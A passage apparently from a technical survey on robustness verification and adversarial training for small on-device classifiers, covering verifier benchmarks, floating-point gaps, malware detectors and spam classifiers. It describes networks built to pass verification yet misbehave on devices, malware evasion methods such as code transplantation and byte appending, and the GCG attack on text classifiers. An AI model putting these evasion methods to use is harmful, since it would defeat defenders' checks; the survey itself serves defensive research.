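If a ReLU's input ranges from −2 to 2, the product u · l is −4 and the penalty is close to +1. If it ranges from 1 to 3, the penalty is close to −1. Training therefore moves the ranges away from zero. The next table compares networks trained with and without this penalty, with the other improvements kept the same. Each entry gives clean accuracy, then the share of test images with a proof.

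| Test | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.9 / 91.6 | 98.7 / 94.3 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.8 / 78.0 | 97.3 / 80.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.6 / 45.5 | 61.1 / 45.9 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.7 / 7.1 | 40.5 / 20.3 |

On digits, the penalty made verification 4 to 13 times faster and lowered clean accuracy by less than half a point. A stronger penalty made it 65 times faster and lowered accuracy by a full point. On CIFAR-10, verification was only 1.6 to 3.7 times faster. At 8/255, the penalty allowed more proofs but lowered clean accuracy by 10 points and accuracy under PGD by 4.5 points. A network with few unstable ReLUs is nearly linear around each input, and Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable ReLUs.

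A larger network of about 2 million parameters was slightly more accurate under PGD on MNIST at 0.3 (93.3%), but the share of images proved robust fell from 80.7% to 59.6% because the verifier timed out on 24% of the images.

### Branch and bound on graphics cards

Newer verifiers spend less time on integer programming and more on cheap bounds, which a graphics card can compute for many cases at once. The best known is α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 edition of the annual verification competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe its three main steps:

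1. It bounds each unstable ReLU between two straight lines, as CROWN does, and improves the slopes by gradient ascent. The slopes are the α in the name.
2. If the bound is still negative, it picks an unstable ReLU and splits the problem into two, one with the ReLU active and one with it inactive.
3. It computes new bounds for both halves, using a multiplier β to take account of the condition that defines each half, and splits again where a bound is still negative.

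In the two-neuron example, the first step gives −0.02 and a single split is enough. The inactive half contains only inputs with x₁ ≤ x₂. If the tool ignored this condition, the lowest score there would be 0.22. Multiplying the condition by β and adding it to the score gives a bound of 0.22 + 0.2β for β up to 1. The best choice is β = 1, which gives the exact answer of 0.42.

The competition gives every tool the same problems, each with a time limit, on rented machines that cost about the same. α,β-CROWN ran on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. The table lists its results on benchmarks whose networks resemble on-device classifiers, with a few larger networks for comparison.

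| Networks | Parameters | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers with 30 inputs | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision advice with 5 inputs | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 at 1/255 | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Malware classifiers | 0.1–1.5 million | 121 | 29 | 0 |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 0.6–1.1 million | 25 | 127 | 28 |
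| ResNets for CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| ResNet for Tiny-ImageNet | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 for ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every problem for the 138-million-parameter network, where some of the permitted changes affect only a single pixel and so leave few neurons unstable. It failed on more than a third of the problems for transformers about 2,000 times smaller, whose attention layers multiply changing quantities together. For the transformers and ResNets, the benchmark designers had removed images that a simple bound could certify, so the verifier would reach a definite answer on a larger share of ordinary images than these counts imply.

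The malware problems were easy by comparison. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs PGD and then one round of bound computation, solved 149 of the 150. Ladner and colleagues had not received a description of that benchmark, so its perturbation budgets and the classifiers' accuracy are unclear.

One benchmark used the CNN7 architecture, trained with the MTL-IBP method. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with up to 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN proved 66.0% of the 10,000 test images robust and timed out on 6.6%. The timeouts alone take more than a week of computing if images are processed one at a time. A wider version had 1.8 points higher clean accuracy but 5.8 points lower certified accuracy, and 14.3% of images timed out. At 8/255, only 1.3% of images timed out, so almost all the images without a proof either had a counterexample or were misclassified even without an attack.

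The organisers check each counterexample by running it, but they don't check proofs. A claimed proof counts unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. The tool ACT claimed proofs for all 200 transformer problems, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. Nobody has independently confirmed ACT's transformer proofs, and the organisers penalised it for ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other benchmarks. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

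### Networks with one-bit weights

A binarised network uses only −1 and +1 as weights, or also 0 if the developer has deleted some connections, and its neurons output 0 or 1. These networks need very little storage, and their arithmetic is mostly counting. Suppose a neuron with weights +1, +1 and −1 outputs 1 when

x₁ + x₂ − x₃ ≥ 1

Since each input is 0 or 1, this means that at least two of the statements "x₁ is on", "x₂ is on" and "x₃ is off" are true. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, turn every neuron into a rule of this kind. They add the attacker's budget and the condition that some wrong class scores higher than the right one, and pass the result to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical rules. Any solution is a counterexample, and if the solver proves that none exists, the input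 is robust. Each count is a whole number, so rounding the threshold up to a whole number does not change any neuron's output, and the proof has no rounding error.

Binarised networks were harder to verify than ordinary ones until Jia and Rinard made three changes. First, their solver counts the true statements directly instead of translating each neuron into many small rules, which made it more than 100 times faster than an unmodified solver. Second, their training method spreads the deleted weights evenly over the layers. For a small undefended digit network, this cut the average solving time on 40 images from 756 seconds to 0.002 seconds, and clean accuracy stayed within 0.3 points. Third, they penalised high neuron thresholds, which cut solving time by a similar amount on a larger network. If a neuron's output depends on whether more than three of its inputs are on, the solver can determine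 the output once four are on, but with a threshold of 150 it has to work much longer.

The next table compares their larger binarised network with the small real-valued network of Xiao and colleagues. Each entry gives clean accuracy, the share of test images with a proof, and the average time per image.

| Test | Binarised network | Real-valued network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.5% / 91.7% / 0.11 s | 98.7% / 94.3% / 5.5 s |
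| MNIST, 0.3 | 96.4% / 77.6% / 0.12 s | 97.3% / 80.7% / 7.1 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 47.4% / 30.5% / 0.18 s | 61.1% / 45.9% / 66 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.0% / 22.6% / 0.18 s | 40.5% / 20.3% / 61 s |

None of the binarised checks timed out. The two networks in each row have different architectures but take up similar amounts of storage. By my layer-by-layer count, the binarised CIFAR-10 network has about 2.5 million weights, around 90% of them zero, and fits in about a third of a megabyte. The real-valued network has about 0.2 million weights and needs 0.9 megabytes as 32-bit numbers. On digits, the binarised network's certified accuracy is about three points lower, but checking it is about 50 times faster. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy is 15 points lower at 2/255, and neither network is accurate enough for most products at 8/255.

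Exact verification also reveals gradient masking. As with 8-bit rounding, PGD has to replace each on-off step with a smooth function. With the usual replacement, a CIFAR-10 network trained at 8/255 had 22.8% accuracy under PGD, but the solver showed that its true robust accuracy was 11.1%. Jia and Rinard then chose the steepness of the smooth function at each pass through the data to make PGD as strong as possible, and in the last passes they also trained on counterexamples from the solver. PGD accuracy rose only to 26.4%, but true robust accuracy doubled to 22.6%.

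Verification is fast enough to check more than one network at once. Jia and Rinard tested a pair of digit classifiers that rejects an input when the two disagree, so an attacker must make both give the same wrong answer. At a budget of 0.3, an attack exists for 17.2% of the test images, compared with 22.4% for the better network alone. The pair correctly classifies 93.3% of unaltered digits, 3 percentage points fewer than the better network.

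One-bit weights alone do not make a network robust or easy to verify. The 2026 competition included three binarised traffic-sign classifiers with 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters and up to 96% accuracy on German signs. Their designers describe ordinary training and mention no defence. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 problems and proved robustness for none.

Many compact networks binarise only some of their layers. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Amir, Wu and colleagues, 2020) extends the general verifier Marabou to handle these networks. Marabou uses an SMT solver, which combines logical rules with arithmetic.

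### Eight-bit networks

Most microcontroller classifiers use 8-bit integers, which are harder to verify than one-bit values. Rounding after each layer adds a step at every level an activation can take, whereas a ReLU has only one bend. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) proves that verifying the exact integer calculation is PSPACE-hard. Verifying the idealised network without rounding is in NP, and most researchers believe that PSPACE-hard problems are harder than any in NP. The paper also proposes three techniques to speed up SMT-based verification of the rounded network. The hardness result describes the worst case as networks grow, so it may still be possible to verify a particular small network.

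A proof about the real-valued network may not hold for the rounded version that runs on the device. With a budget of 0.14, the two-neuron network's score never falls below 0.02. Suppose the device rounds each neuron's output to the nearest 0.05. At the permitted input (0.60, 0.26), the neurons output 0.86 and 0.34, which round to 0.85 and 0.35. The score is then exactly zero, so the classifier no longer outputs "safe".

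A developer can allow for rounding error by requiring a larger margin. Each of the two outputs can be off by at most 0.025, so a proof for the real-valued network with a margin above 0.05 also holds for the rounded network. At a budget of 0.12, the lowest real-valued score is 0.06, which is enough. In a deep network, each layer can amplify the rounding errors of earlier layers, and the required margin may be larger than most inputs have. Interval bounds on the rounded network need no extra margin, but they are looser than an exact answer.

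### When the proof does not describe the device

A proof of robustness may not hold for a network that runs in floating-point arithmetic. Verifiers normally analyse the network using exact real numbers, or simulate those numbers with rounding errors of their own. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard used this mismatch to construct adversarial examples for networks that an exact verifier had declared robust.

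In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue that every current verifier they know of bounds a network's ideal output, without rounding error, instead of the output a device computes. They prove that a bound on the ideal output need not contain the computed one. The result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions. In double precision, rounding down, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0 from left to right, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. Graphics cards and parallel software can change the order from one run to the next.

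Szász and colleagues then built networks that detect the environment they run in and give wrong outputs only in a chosen one. A simple version relies only on a difference in precision. A neuron that computes 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 outputs 1 in double precision and 0 in single precision. If the network adds a large number to a wrong class whenever this neuron outputs 0, it behaves normally in a verifier that uses double precision but gives wrong answers on every input on a phone that uses single precision. Jia and Rinard's attack also needs a difference in precision, but the networks that Szász and colleagues built can exploit the order of operations alone. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable.

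Only an attacker who supplies the network or can change its weights before release can plant these hidden behaviours. They are a serious concern for a company that buys a pretrained classifier along with a certificate. An attacker who only holds a copy of an honestly trained network has to look for inputs whose proven margin is so thin that ordinary rounding error can erase it. Single-precision arithmetic makes relative errors of about one part in 17 million per operation, so this attacker will find few such inputs unless the network amplifies the errors heavily. The developer can guard against those few by requiring a small positive margin instead of zero.

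False counterexamples are less of a problem, because the developer can run each one on the device. The competition now similarly runs every counterexample on a fixed version of standard software, and accepts it fully only if the output breaks the rule without any tolerance. Phones may run other software, so a developer should repeat the test on the shipped runtime. Cameras deliver whole brightness levels, so a counterexample with fractional pixel values may stop working when the developer rounds it.

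Integer networks have an advantage in exact verification because whole-number addition gives the same result in any order, as long as the total does not overflow. An exact proof can therefore describe the device's calculation completely if the verifier copies the runtime's rounding rules. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors have a known limit, as a possible route to proofs that hold in practice.

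### Which on-device classifiers are small enough

Exact verification easily handles fully connected networks with a few thousand parameters and a few dozen inputs. α,β-CROWN settled every such problem in the competition within seconds or minutes. On-device examples include classifiers that take a handful of sensor readings or a short numerical summary made by another program.

Exact verification is feasible for convolutional networks with about 0.1 to 2 million parameters if the developer trains them for it. The MLPerf Tiny ResNet-8, with 0.08 million parameters, is smaller than the networks that Xiao and colleagues verified in 2018. The loss in accuracy depends heavily on the task. It is about one percentage point on digits, but on CIFAR-10 even the 2/255 networks of Xiao and colleagues misclassify almost 40% of unaltered images. If developers use only adversarial training, verification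 will mostly time out, as CTBENCH found with CNN7.

MobileNetV2 has 2.2 million parameters, slightly fewer than the two CIFAR-100 ResNets, but it has about 50 layers to their 19 and 21, and bounds loosen with depth. Even though the ResNets were trained with CROWN bounds, α,β-CROWN left 20% of their verification problems unsolved. A standard phone classifier trained with PGD or TRADES is therefore not verifiable today at useful budgets. Attention-based networks are also a poor choice for verification, even below 0.1 million parameters.

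Unlike larger networks, a small network that takes only a few numbers as input can be verified over every input the device could receive, so an attacker has no starting point outside the proof. One competition benchmark tests this on control networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs, where a rule must hold over the entire range of operating conditions. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 problems, six with proofs and six with counterexamples. A classifier with a few bounded sensor inputs could have the same kind of guarantee, for example that no reading above a danger threshold ever produces the answer "normal". Holding the weights would not help an attacker break that guarantee, provided that the shipped runtime matches the verified calculation.

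## Experiments on malware and other security classifiers

An image budget such as 8/255 limits an attacker to changes that a person would hardly notice. Malware authors don't have this constraint because nobody reads a program's bytes before running it, so they can change a file a great deal as long as it still works. Adding a megabyte of unused data to the end of a program usually doesn't affect its behaviour, but changing one byte of its code can break it. On an ordinary PC, the byte 74 (in hexadecimal) can mean "jump if equal" and 75 "jump if not equal", so changing a byte by one can reverse a decision in the program. A limit on how much each value can change therefore allows changes that break the malware and forbids changes that leave it working. Certificates for image budgets have the same problem when applied to programs.

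### Feature space and problem space

Many malware classifiers take as input a list of numbers, called features, that other software computes from the file. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish two kinds of attack on such classifiers. A feature-space attack changes the numbers, while a problem-space attack has to produce a real object, such as a program that still runs, whose features fool the classifier.

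DREBIN, an Android malware detector, gives each app a 1 or a 0 for many properties, such as the permissions it requests and the system functions it calls. Suppose a malicious app scores 1.2 above the detection threshold, and the attacker sees from the weights that calling a certain calendar function lowers the score by 2.0. In feature space, the attacker changes one 0 to a 1 and the app passes. In problem space, the attacker has to add calendar code to the app, which also turns on other features. If those raise the score by 0.9, the app is still 0.1 above the threshold, so the attacker has to add something else. Pierazzi and colleagues call these unwanted additions side-effect features.

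They list four things that a problem-space attack must specify:

- the changes the attacker can make automatically, such as adding code but not removing it;
- the behaviour that must stay the same, and the tests that check it;
- how the result can pass for a normal object when a person inspects it;
- the filtering it must survive before it reaches the classifier.

Earlier attacks often failed on the last point. For example, one attack added single entries to the manifest, the file where an Android app declares its permissions. A scanner could defeat this attack by ignoring permissions the code never uses.

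Pierazzi and colleagues cut working code out of harmless apps and transplanted it into malware. In tests on a collection of 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, their attack evaded DREBIN and a hardened version called Sec-SVM, taking a few minutes per app on average. Both classifiers are linear, with one weight per feature, so an attacker who holds the weights can see which features make an app look harmless. The step that converts an app into features has no usable gradient, but the attacker can use the weights to choose which piece of code to try next.

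### Adversarial training on the bytes of a program

*Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016), one of the first attempts at adversarial training in this field, continued the training of finished networks on 20, 100 or 250 altered malware samples. This generally made the networks harder to fool, but using more samples made some of them easier to fool again, with up to 79% of attacks succeeding. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) tested four defences against twelve attacks and found that, of the methods borrowed from image classification, only adversarial training worked well.

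*Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (Lucas, Pai and colleagues, 2023) reports the most thorough white-box test on real programs. Its main network, MalConv, reads up to 2 megabytes of a Windows program directly. The network is small, with about 1 million parameters by its published layer sizes, but it turns each byte into eight numbers. A full-length file therefore produces about 17 million intermediate values, which is manageable on a PC but far too much for a microcontroller.

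A malware scanner checks far more harmless files than malicious ones, so even a 1% false-positive rate means 1,000 false alarms per 100,000 harmless files. Researchers therefore set the detection threshold to flag a fixed share of harmless files, then report the detection rate, which is the share of malware caught. MalConv caught 96.1% of unaltered malware at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The test was easier than real use in one respect, because the collection of 278,316 programs included only clear cases, which either no antivirus product or at least 40 of them had flagged.

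Lucas and colleagues used three attacks, each designed to keep the program working:

- Displacement moves blocks of instructions elsewhere in the file and fills the gaps with instructions that do nothing, chosen to look harmless to the network.
- In-place replacement rewrites instructions without moving them. For example, it replaces "add 24" with "subtract −24", or swaps the roles of two registers.
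- The appending attack adds bytes at the end of the file. It takes a gradient step on the eight numbers that represent each added byte, then picks the real byte whose numbers are closest.

The first two also depend on the weights, because they keep a rewrite only if it moves the network's internal representation of the file in a direction that raises the loss. During testing, each attack had up to 200 passes over each of 100 malicious programs, and Lucas and colleagues ran everything five times. An attack succeeded if the file's score fell below the threshold that gives a 0.1% false positive rate.

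The table shows the detection rate on unaltered malware and the success rates of the attacks after one pass through the training data. Lower success rates are better for the defender.

| Training attacks | Detection rate at 0.1% false positives | Displacement succeeds | Replacement succeeds | Appending succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 90% | 26% | 84% |
| Random displacement, ignoring the weights | 95% | 78% | 28% | 80% |
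| Displacement | 94.8% | 14% | 15% | 65% |
| Replacement | 95.4% | 81% | 10% | 83% |
| Appending | 90.1% | 66% | 16% | 30% |
| All three | 91.2% | 14% | 13% | 21% |

Adversarial training reduced the success of each attack by at least half when the network had trained on that attack, and lowered the detection rate by 1 to 6 points. Protection against attacks not used in training varied. Training on replacement barely helped against displacement, and training on random changes helped little against any attack. With only 100 test files, differences of a few points between rows could be due to chance.

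Training against stronger attacks did not always make the network more robust. When Lucas and colleagues trained with attacks that appended up to 5% of the file size instead of 1%, the detection rate fell to 17%. The appending attack then succeeded 94% of the time, more often than against the undefended network. The network had become bad at telling harmless files from malicious ones, so the detection threshold had to rise to keep false positives at 0.1%, which made it easier for an attacker to get a malicious file's score below it.

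An attacker with the weights would try all three methods and keep whichever worked. Against the network trained on all three, this attacker gets at least 21% of the test files through. If those files are typical of the malware that the network normally detects, the network would stop at most about 72% of this attacker's malware (79% of 91.2%). On a set of attacks that were not used in its training, such as renaming or adding sections of a file, its accuracy was 49%, compared with 23% for the original network.

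Other defences reduce detection more or protect less against an attacker who has the weights. Hiding a random quarter of the code bytes from the network cut the success rate of displacement attacks only from 86% to 65%, and it lowered the detection rate from 96% to 56%. Blanking all non-code bytes works well against appended bytes, but an attacker may be able to disguise which bytes are code.

The developer needs a great deal of computation before release. Each altered program took between 30 seconds and a few hours to make, and Lucas and colleagues calculated that one pass through the training data with the original attack settings would take about 31 years. They cut the time to between one and ten days by limiting the training attacks to at most ten passes, fixing slow code, and running more than 140 worker processes on 13 servers. Lucas, Lin and colleagues address the same problem in *Training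 Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*.

### Whether the training attacks must produce working programs

Most of that computation goes into keeping the altered programs functional. If training on broken programs worked as well, adversarial training would be nearly as simple as it is for images. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) examines this possibility for text classification, botnet detection and malware classification. It concludes that unrealistic examples that take little computation to generate can protect against realistic attacks, but only under specific conditions.

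Lucas and colleagues tested a shortcut of this kind, a "greedy" method that overwrites the 1% of bytes that influence the network most, whether or not the program still runs. After this training, displacement attacks succeeded 67% of the time, replacement 22% and appending 54%. All three rates are lower than for the undefended network, but the detection rate fell to 86%, the largest loss of any successful method in their comparison.

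On Android, the effect of adversarial training depends on the classifier and its features. Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, trained linear classifiers, decision trees and neural networks on two sets of yes-or-no features: DREBIN's, which are numerous and mostly zero, and RAMDA's, which are fewer and denser. The limit on how many features an attack could change ranged from 5 to 100. Two of the training attacks, PGD and JSMA, did not ensure that a real app could have the altered features. JSMA's examples usually fool the classifier less decisively than PGD's. The other two attacks made realistic changes. PK-Greedy, which comes from the work of Pierazzi and colleagues, has perfect knowledge of the classifier, and EvadeDroid has none.

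Bostani and colleagues report clean performance as an F1 score, which combines the share of malware that a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The table gives F1 before and after training, and all attacks within a row have the same budget.

| Classifier and features | Ordinary training | PGD | JSMA | PK-Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, DREBIN | 88.9% | 89.7% | 89.0% | 89.1% |
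| Linear classifier, DREBIN | 86.1% | 72.6% | 82.5% | 85.1% |
| Decision tree, DREBIN | 81.4% | 79.4% | 80.8% | 82.1% |
| Neural network, RAMDA | 82.8% | 81.5% | 81.3% | 82.6% |
| Linear classifier, RAMDA | 71.3% | 51.8% | 54.6% | 70.9% |
| Decision tree, RAMDA | 79.5% | 63.8% | 72.3% | 77.5% |

The neural networks lost almost nothing whichever attack they trained on. Linear classifiers lost up to 20 points when trained on unrealistic attacks and almost nothing when trained on realistic ones. A linear classifier has a single straight boundary, so shifting it to cover impossible apps also changes how it classifies real ones. Capacity matters here as it did for images, but the comparison is between types of classifier, so it does not show how large a neural network has to be.

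In some cases, training with realistic attacks protected against a narrower range of attacks than training with unrealistic ones. On DREBIN's features, a neural network trained with PK-Greedy reached 63.6% robust accuracy against PK-Greedy but 0.3% against EvadeDroid. Training with JSMA, an unrealistic attack, gave 59.3% and 48.4% respectively. But on the denser RAMDA features, training the network with EvadeDroid protected it against both realistic attacks.

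The 0.3% matters to anyone who ships a classifier because EvadeDroid, without access to the weights, defeated a network that resisted a perfect-knowledge attack. Bostani and colleagues warn against assuming that the perfect-knowledge attack is the worst case. An attacker who holds the weights can run both attacks, so the network's true white-box robustness is close to zero. When a less informed attack beats a better informed one, that is also a warning sign of gradient masking.

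Earlier studies often reported the robust accuracy of a hardened classifier without saying how well the ordinary one did. Bostani and colleagues correct for this with

relative gain = (R_hardened − R_ordinary) / (100 − R_ordinary)

where R is robust accuracy in percent. If an ordinary classifier resists 40% of attacks and the hardened one resists 70%, adversarial training has closed half of the remaining gap.

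Bostani and colleagues also found that a classifier with a smoother decision boundary can be less robust, which complicates the link between smoothness and robustness that the law of robustness relies on. They measured smoothness by how often a classifier's answer changes at random points near a training example. Among PGD-trained classifiers on RAMDA features, the decision trees had the smoothest boundaries and the neural networks by far the roughest. But against PK-Greedy at a budget of 55, the tree's robust accuracy was 18.8% and the network's was 58.6%. They conclude that robustness on yes-or-no features depends mainly on whether training and attack alter the same features.

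The linear classifier scored highest in that comparison, at 76.0%, although PGD training had also cut its F1 by about 20 points on these features. The attacks targeted only malware, so a classifier that raises more false alarms can look more robust. F1 is not measured at a fixed false-positive rate, so these figures are hard to compare with the detection rates of Lucas and colleagues.

### Classifiers that added content cannot fool

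Malware authors want only one kind of error, which is malware classified as benign. They can easily make a program import a library it never uses, but removing a library it needs is hard. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) use this asymmetry in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* to build a classifier that resists such additions without adversarial training.

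A classifier f is monotonic if

x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′)

where x ≤ x′ means that every feature of x is at most the corresponding feature of x′. If an attacker can only raise features, the malicious score can never fall.

Suppose a linear classifier flags a program as malware when 3a − 4b − 1 is positive, where a is 1 if the program overwrites many files and b is 1 if it imports a graphics library common in games. Ransomware with a = 1 and b = 0 scores 2. If its author adds an unused import of the graphics library, the score falls to −2 and the classifier no longer flags it. A monotonic linear classifier cannot have negative weights, so b is removed, the score becomes 3a − 1, and the import has no effect. But a harmless game that overwrites many files during an update now scores 2 instead of −2. To keep false alarms rare, the developer has to raise the threshold, and the classifier then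 misses some malware.

Incer and colleagues kept 8 of 13 feature categories, choosing those that an attacker can easily change in at most one direction. They dropped features such as network addresses and file header data, which an attacker can change at will. They also rewrote some features to fit this rule, such as replacing a count of opened files with a series of yes-or-no questions (at least 2, at least 4, at least 8 and so on), since an attacker can open extra files but cannot easily open fewer. About 100,000 of the original 200,000 features remained.

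The classifier has 1,000 decision trees, each at most five decisions deep. Together they contain at most 31,000 decisions and 32,000 output values, which take up about a quarter of a megabyte at four bytes each. The features are a bigger obstacle to running it on a device, because many come from executing the program in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and one comes from a reputation service.

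The data cover 1.1 million programs scanned between 2011 and 2014. For each of five dates, Incer and colleagues trained on scans before the date and tested on those just after it. At a false-positive rate of about 1%, the monotonic classifier detected 61.9% of malware on average, and an ordinary classifier with all the features detected 74.6%. The gap ranged from 8 to 20 points across the dates. It includes losses from both dropping features and the monotonic constraint, which the experiment does not separate.

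A developer can recover most of the loss by running both classifiers and flagging a file if either one flags it. One such pair detected 73% of the malware at a false-positive rate of about 1%. The monotonic classifier alone detected 56%, which an attacker cannot reduce by adding content to a file, but an attacker could eliminate the other 17 percentage points.

Incer and colleagues assume that the attacker knows every parameter and may make any number of the permitted changes. Their protection comes from a proof, so publishing the weights does not weaken it. They ran no attacks, and the proof depends on their judgement of which changes are hard. A determined malware author can rewrite a program to do without a suspicious library, and Incer and colleagues accept that their method only makes evasion harder.

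Even without evasion attacks, a classifier's accuracy declines quickly after training. The monotonic classifier trained on scans up to March 2013 flagged about 9% of harmless files in February 2014, nine times the intended rate, and detected only 49% of malware. The ordinary classifier had nearly the same false-positive rate. On a device that rarely receives updates, this decline would reduce accuracy more than the monotonic constraint would.

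*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) generalises the idea. A developer can train any classifier using only features that are hard to change, or train a monotonic classifier using only features that an attacker can increase but not decrease. Many common features meet neither condition. For example, in a histogram of byte values, appending 1,000 bytes to a 1,000-byte file halves the share of each value not among the added bytes.

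The paper also proves that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotonic one after suitable processing of the features. This is because the robust detector's own output can serve as a feature. The attacker cannot lower it, and a classifier that repeats it is monotonic. The hard part is finding such features, and the paper proposes ERDALT, a framework that learns the processing together with a monotonic classifier.

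### Verified properties for documents and other inputs

A developer can also state a rule and train the classifier until a verifier proves that it obeys the rule, instead of fixing the classifier's form. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) note in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* that PDF classifiers with 99% accuracy and fewer than 0.1% false positives still fail against simple evasion. One of their rules is that a malicious PDF must still be classified as malicious however many pages from harmless documents an attacker inserts. They train on provable bounds, as certified training does for images, but the permitted changes are insertions and deletions in the document.

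They then attacked the classifier with full access to its weights, using attacks that were not limited to the changes in the rules. Its robust accuracy was 7% higher than that of every baseline, and evading it took up to 10 times as many feature changes and up to 21 times as many edits to the PDF. The verified rules also made other attacks take more work, although the gain in robust accuracy was small. Making 21 times as many edits may not be much of an obstacle to an attacker who automates them on a private copy of the classifier.

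Each of these proofs covers one PDF, as an image certificate covers one image. *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) aims for rules that hold for every possible input. It defines five, including monotonicity. Training alternates between a booster, which adds capacity to the classifier, and a fixer, which removes violations of the rules. Such rules suit on-device malware classifiers better because they cover any file an attacker might start from.

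### Monotonic models in Microsoft Defender

Microsoft adopted the method of Incer and colleagues in its antivirus product, Defender. According to the company, it deployed its first monotonic models, which were logistic regressions, in late 2018 and later had three monotonic classifiers in use. On about 200,000 devices a month, one of them blocked malware that no other model caught. Microsoft says the monotonic models detect less malware overall than its ordinary models, but gives no figure, and it runs the two kinds alongside each other.

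These models ran in the cloud, so attackers did not have the weights. The software on the PC sent a description of a suspicious file's features to Microsoft's servers, which returned a verdict. Microsoft presents this as a protection in itself, because malware authors can no longer test new versions offline. Its figures come from monotonic models deployed this way, so they are not evidence of how well a copy shipped to devices would resist attackers.

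Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018) describes lightweight models built into the Defender client as the first layer of machine-learning protection, with cloud models behind them. An attacker can study the client models offline, so these models have a greater need than the cloud models for a guarantee that holds even when the attacker has the weights.

Incer and colleagues' guarantee depends on malware authors being unable to obtain a digital signature from a trusted company, and their classifier may count the absence of one as suspicious. But Microsoft lists several malware families that carried valid signatures, often because the attackers had impersonated legitimate businesses to get certificates. Incer and colleagues accept only well-known signers with at least 100 harmless programs and no malicious ones, which would exclude most impostors but not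 a certificate stolen from a large company. Microsoft's monotonic models don't use signatures.

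## Experiments on small text classifiers

Spam filters, phishing detectors and comment moderation tools classify text whose authors can change it at will. Google (2023) describes how spammers swap letters for look-alikes from other alphabets, insert invisible characters and stuff messages with harmless words. Like malware authors, spammers don't have to keep their changes small.

### Why text has no small budget

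Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker can only swap, add or remove whole tokens, so no change to text is as small as making a pixel one level brighter. Adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while adding twenty other words may leave it unchanged. A limit on the number of changed tokens therefore preserves meaning less reliably than the 8/255 limit preserves what a photograph shows. Researchers usually restrict the kind of change instead, most often to adding a few tokens at the end.

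A spammer can get past a linear filter by adding words with negative weights, just as malware can get past a linear detector by adding an unused import. With a neural network, an attacker can't identify the best words from the weights so easily, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 ten-token endings. The standard white-box attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the gradient to estimate which single-token swaps would raise the loss most. It runs the classifier on a batch of these candidates, keeps the best one and repeats. The trial runs are necessary because tokens lie far apart in the network's internal representation, and the gradient only roughly predicts the effect of such a large change.

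### Classifiers from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, used GCG to measure how size affects robustness. Their main models come from Pythia, a family of ten language models trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text. They replaced each model's output layer with a two-class one and trained the model further on 20,000 examples of each task. They also tested Qwen2.5, a newer family whose smallest model has 0.5 billion parameters. Only the smallest Pythia classifier, with 7.6 million parameters, is small in the sense used here.

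The table gives clean accuracy for the smallest and largest Pythia classifiers, taking the lowest result from repeated runs.

| Task | 7.6 million parameters | 11.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Spam: is this email spam? | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| IMDB: is this film review positive? | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| PasswordMatch: are two strings the same? | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| WordLength: which word is longer? | 87.6% | 96.0% |
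| Helpful: which AI reply is more helpful? | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Harmless: which AI reply is less harmful? | 59.4% | 68.8% |

For spam, a classifier about 1,500 times smaller is only one point less accurate, so a developer has little reason to ship a large one if nobody attacks it.

Howe and colleagues report the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified texts that the attack flips. Without adversarial training, larger classifiers were harder to fool on only some tasks. On film reviews, GCG fooled the smallest classifier almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a classifier with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on WordLength size made no visible difference. They kept the attack weak, running ten rounds of GCG on some tasks and two on others, to keep success rates away from 0% and 100%.

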